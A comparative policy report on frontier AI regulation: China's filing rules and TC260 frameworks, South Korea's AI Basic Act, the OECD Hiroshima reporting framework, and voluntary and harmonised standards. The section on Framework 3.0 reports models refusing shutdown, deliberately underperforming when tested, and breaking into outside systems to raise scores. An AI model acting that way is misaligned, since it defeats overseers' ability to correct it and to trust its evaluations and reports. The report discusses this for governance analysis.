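| Model answers test questions | 1,000 questions | at least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Model gets questions it should refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused |
| Model gets questions it should answer | 300 questions | at most 5% refused |

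Developers must also check each source of data separately and may not use one if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. They therefore have to know in some detail where their data came from. But the pass marks can let through a lot of unacceptable material. If 2% of a dataset of a billion documents were unacceptable, that would be 20 million documents. Reviewers who read 4,000 documents at random would find about 80 unacceptable ones, which is half the 160 that the rule allows.

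"Unacceptable" refers to a list of 31 risks in five groups, which include content contrary to socialist core values, discrimination, and infringement of other people's rights. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) interprets the standards as a response to the leadership's worry that AI tools will produce content the Communist Party finds objectionable. A developer that follows them will tell the CAC much more about the content its model produces than about the model's capabilities. The 2024 document asks developers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of these.

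*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard based on that document, took effect on 1 November 2025. It comes from SAMR, China's market regulator, and SAC, its standards agency. According to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, the introduction to an English translation, the standard has much more detail than an earlier draft on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has permission.

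The standard is formally only a recommendation, and CSET doubts that China can enforce its stricter parts while companies are competing fiercely and releasing models quickly. The doubt seems justified for copyright, because a regulator reading a filing can't easily tell whether a developer had permission for every book. It is less convincing for the tests of a model's answers, because officials can put the same questions to the model themselves. According to its introduction, the standard also supports the filing process, so a company that wants to launch has a strong reason to follow it.

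### What the public learns from a Chinese filing

The CAC regularly publishes a list of the services that have completed the process. By the end of 2024 it had registered 302 services, 238 of them that year, and local offices had registered another 105 applications built on filed models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. The list names each model and the company behind it. Like New York's planned register, it shows who is covered but includes almost no information about the models.

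The government does not publish the assessments. Under the Interim Measures, officials can also require a developer to explain the sources, size and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works, but they must keep trade secrets confidential. Officials can suspend the service if the developer refuses to correct a violation. A Chinese rightsholder may therefore learn more about some models from the summaries that DeepSeek, ByteDance and others have published for European readers than from anything those companies filed in China.

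The Interim Measures don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese company could use a stronger model internally without filing it. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, so they don't have to file with the CAC either.

Some Chinese test results reach the public in limited form. CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, tested the coding safety of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and reported the results in July 2025. It rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", the best category. But the institute anonymised most of the results in its later research report, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out. Customers can learn from such results that some Chinese models carry serious risks, but usually not which ones.

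### Framework 3.0 and frontier risks

On 14 September 2026, TC260 released the third version of its AI safety framework, China's most detailed statement on frontier risks that year, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. The committee wrote it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats closed development as a safety problem in itself. The developer of a closed model designs the safeguards alone, so they are opaque, hard for outsiders to audit and impossible for users to adjust. The framework also recognizes that people can weaken or remove an open model's safeguards, and that the developer can't repair every copy once others have downloaded it. The criticism of closed models is fair, though it falls mainly on American companies because China's leading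 developers mostly release their weights.

The framework also warns that AI systems are beginning to improve themselves and that people might not be able to predict or control their progress. It cites reports of models that refused to shut down, deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke into real outside systems to raise their scores. The last example closely resembles the break-in at Hugging Face, though the committee names no company.

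None of this requires developers to disclose anything. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, explains in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework is guidance without legal force, but regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising companies. Developers therefore have a reason to read it carefully, though it gives outsiders no right to audit a closed model.

Chinese law has few binding rules on the most capable models. A new AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law, in effect since January 2026, added no specific requirements for developers. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, says the country doesn't require regular adversarial testing of frontier models. In an interview quoted by ChinAI, she says oversight depends mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government". A researcher who notices a dangerous capability may well report it, but a company under pressure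 to release a model could persuade itself that there was nothing to report. Legislators could define developers' duties instead of relying on conscience. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered draft AI laws written by Chinese experts, but these are proposals.

### South Korea's safety duty for the largest models

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Yoo (2026) reports that the government presents the country as the second jurisdiction, after the EU, to have a comprehensive AI law. Most of the Act concerns how companies use AI. For example, it requires them to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI and to take extra care with "high-impact" uses such as medical devices and loan decisions.

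Article 32 is the part that applies to frontier development. It covers high-performance systems, whatever their use, and Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that a system can fall under both this article and the high-impact rules. AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says* puts the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, as in the American state laws. The developer of a system above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must then submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

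The Act doesn't require the developer or the ministry to publish these results, so Koreans learn less from this duty than Californians do from the frameworks published under SB 53. The Act may not cover a model that never leaves the company, because it defines an AI developer as someone who both develops AI and provides it to others.

The law reaches foreign companies whose conduct affects Korean users or the Korean market. This is important for Article 32 because most of the models above the threshold are probably American. A foreign developer without an office in the country must appoint a local representative if it has more than 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in annual revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or a million daily users in Korea. The representative is responsible for submitting the safety results. According to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must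 Appoint Local Representatives*, the ministry was already preparing in September 2025 to apply this requirement to both companies. The US International Trade Administration says a company may also need a representative if Korea has fined it for ignoring an order.

A local representative gives the ministry someone in Korea to question, when it might otherwise have nobody. It doesn't help the ministry find out whether a foreign developer has calculated its training computation correctly or described its tests honestly.

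### Small fines and a year without them

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, about a fiftieth of the maximum for one violation in California. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) lists failing to appoint a representative, refusing an inspection and violating a corrective order among the grounds for a fine. Failing to submit the safety results isn't one of them. If a developer didn't submit them, the ministry would have to order it to comply and could fine it only for ignoring the order.

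The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. AlgeriaTech argues that this grace period affects only fines, and that officials can still inspect companies, demand data and suspend a service that threatens safety. But according to the International Trade Administration, the ministry will generally postpone fact-finding investigations too, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations. The two accounts are compatible if the ministry has kept its legal powers but plans to use them rarely. In that case, a developer that files a poor safety report in 2026 faces little risk of enforcement.

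*South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, accuses the government of neutralising the Act by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. It quotes ministry documents that describe the effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The criticism is fair for 2026. After that, much will depend on whether the ministry is willing to suspend a service, because losing access to Korean customers would cost a large developer far more than $20,000.

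Legislators have since concentrated on promoting AI. Amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026 require public bodies to consider AI products first when buying and provide support for people who have difficulty using AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). Companies were still asking for clearer criteria for high-impact AI.

### The Hiroshima Process questionnaire

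The G7 countries began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency. It produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, with 11 actions such as assessing risks before release and reporting on a system's capabilities and limitations. At first nobody had a regular way to check whether companies that supported the code were following it, so the OECD launched a reporting framework on 7 February 2025. The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that does policy research.

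Participants fill in a questionnaire and the OECD publishes their answers. The 2025 questions covered risk management, incident reporting, information security, internal governance, labelling of AI-generated content and safety research. They are mostly about how an organisation works, such as how it defines and classifies types of AI risk. A company can answer without giving the size, training data or test scores of any model.

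OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first 19 reports. The first round eventually produced 25, according to OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The participants include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Japanese companies such as NTT and Fujitsu. EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* also mentions advisory, research and educational institutions. Organisations can now report at any time, and the OECD's next review will include those whose reports were submitted by 1 September 2026.

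Participation is voluntary, and the OECD does not penalize participants whose answers lack detail. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* explains that the OECD lists participants on its website but stresses that a listing is not an endorsement or certification. A frontier developer that gives the OECD a false answer about catastrophic risk might still violate California's SB 53, which bans misleading statements on that subject wherever the developer makes them.

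### How much the voluntary reports add

Sceptics say that voluntary reports contain little that companies hadn't already made public. The OECD's own study of 20 submissions, in which Perset and Fialho Esposito examined how organisations identify and manage risks, gives some support to this view. According to EACCNY's account, many participants were developing more sophisticated methods, including adversarial testing and AI tools for evaluation. This is useful to know about a telecommunications company, but readers of OpenAI's or Anthropic's system cards already knew that those developers used such methods.

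Anthropic is a good test case because it had published a safety framework and several system cards before the questionnaire existed, so it could answer most of the questions on risk by summarising or linking to them. Researchers for the Foundation Model Transparency Index searched public documents later in 2025, and should have found it if Anthropic's report had also revealed much about how it builds models. But they gave almost no points for what goes into a model to either Anthropic or OpenAI, which had also reported to the OECD.

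This comparison is limited because the Index scores a company on one model, so a report about the whole organisation could contain new information that earns no points. A clear account of who inside the company can stop a release would be valuable even without information about data. But the comparison shows that the reports did not fill the largest gaps.

Kerry, Kornbluh and colleagues (2026), who study technology policy at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, are more favourable and call the framework a significant advance in international AI governance. The main argument for this view is that answers to the same questions are easier to compare than documents that each company designed for itself. Annual updates would also let readers see when a company stopped mentioning a practice. Companies that don't publish system cards may be disclosing their methods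 for the first time.

The sceptics are therefore largely right about frontier developers and less so about everyone else. That difference is likely to widen because the OECD began streamlining the questionnaire in early 2026. Its deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, told IT-Online that the simpler process would particularly support small and medium-sized companies. More of them may take part, but a shorter form is unlikely to get new details from OpenAI. Asking frontier developers a few extra questions, such as how much computation their largest model took, would better test whether voluntary reporting can reveal anything they prefer to withhold.

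### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A technical standard is an agreed description of how to do something, usually written by a committee of experts from companies, governments and universities. The best-known one for AI developers is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and records an organisation should have for handling AI risks. A company can pay an outside auditor to certify that it meets the standard, as Anthropic did in January 2025.

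Customers can learn from the certificate that the company has an orderly process, but not how dangerous a model is or what data went into it, because the standard sets no capability tests and doesn't require companies to publish the audit. Anyone who wants to know exactly what a certified company has agreed to do must buy the standard.

ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, but a law can make it indirectly enforceable. In California, a large developer's published framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards. If a developer writes that it "maintains an AI management system that conforms to ISO/IEC 42001" and then stops doing the internal audits the standard requires, it has broken its own framework, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

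Under the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards bodies, write these standards at the Commission's request. A standard becomes harmonised once the Commission has approved it and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal. A regulator that disputes a company's compliance has to show why following the standard wasn't enough. Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* stresses that companies may ignore the standards and interpret the law themselves, but then they don't get the presumption.

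That arrangement gives standards committees considerable influence over what the law requires in practice. If a committee decided that developers should record a type of test result, most companies would probably do so, even though no legislator had voted for it. Large companies can afford to send experts to years of meetings, but small rightsholders' groups often can't.

### No harmonised standard for general-purpose models

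The European standards now being written don't cover general-purpose models, which matter most here. The Council of the EU's 2025 presentation *Standards in support of AI Act* describes the standards as a way to comply with the rules on high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as recruitment. The makers of these systems have different duties from the developers of general-purpose models.

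Even that work has run late. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted what they called exceptional measures to finish the key standards by the end of 2026, including a small group of experts to complete six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). One standard, on the quality management that makers of high-risk systems need, was adopted on 12 July 2026 and came into force on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Adoption and entry into force don't by themselves create a presumption of compliance. The European Commission reviews each finished standard before deciding whether to publish its reference.

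The Commission has put off requesting standards for general-purpose models until it sees how well the Code of Practice works, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. There is a good case for waiting. The Commission requested the high-risk standards in May 2023, and the one on quality management took more than three years. A standard for testing frontier models that was begun in late 2026 and took as long would arrive around the end of 2029, when its tests might no longer measure anything useful.

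Waiting also has drawbacks. No harmonised standard exists, so Meta, which refused to sign the Code, can't follow one to gain the presumption instead, and the Commission has no agreed technical standard for judging Meta's own methods.
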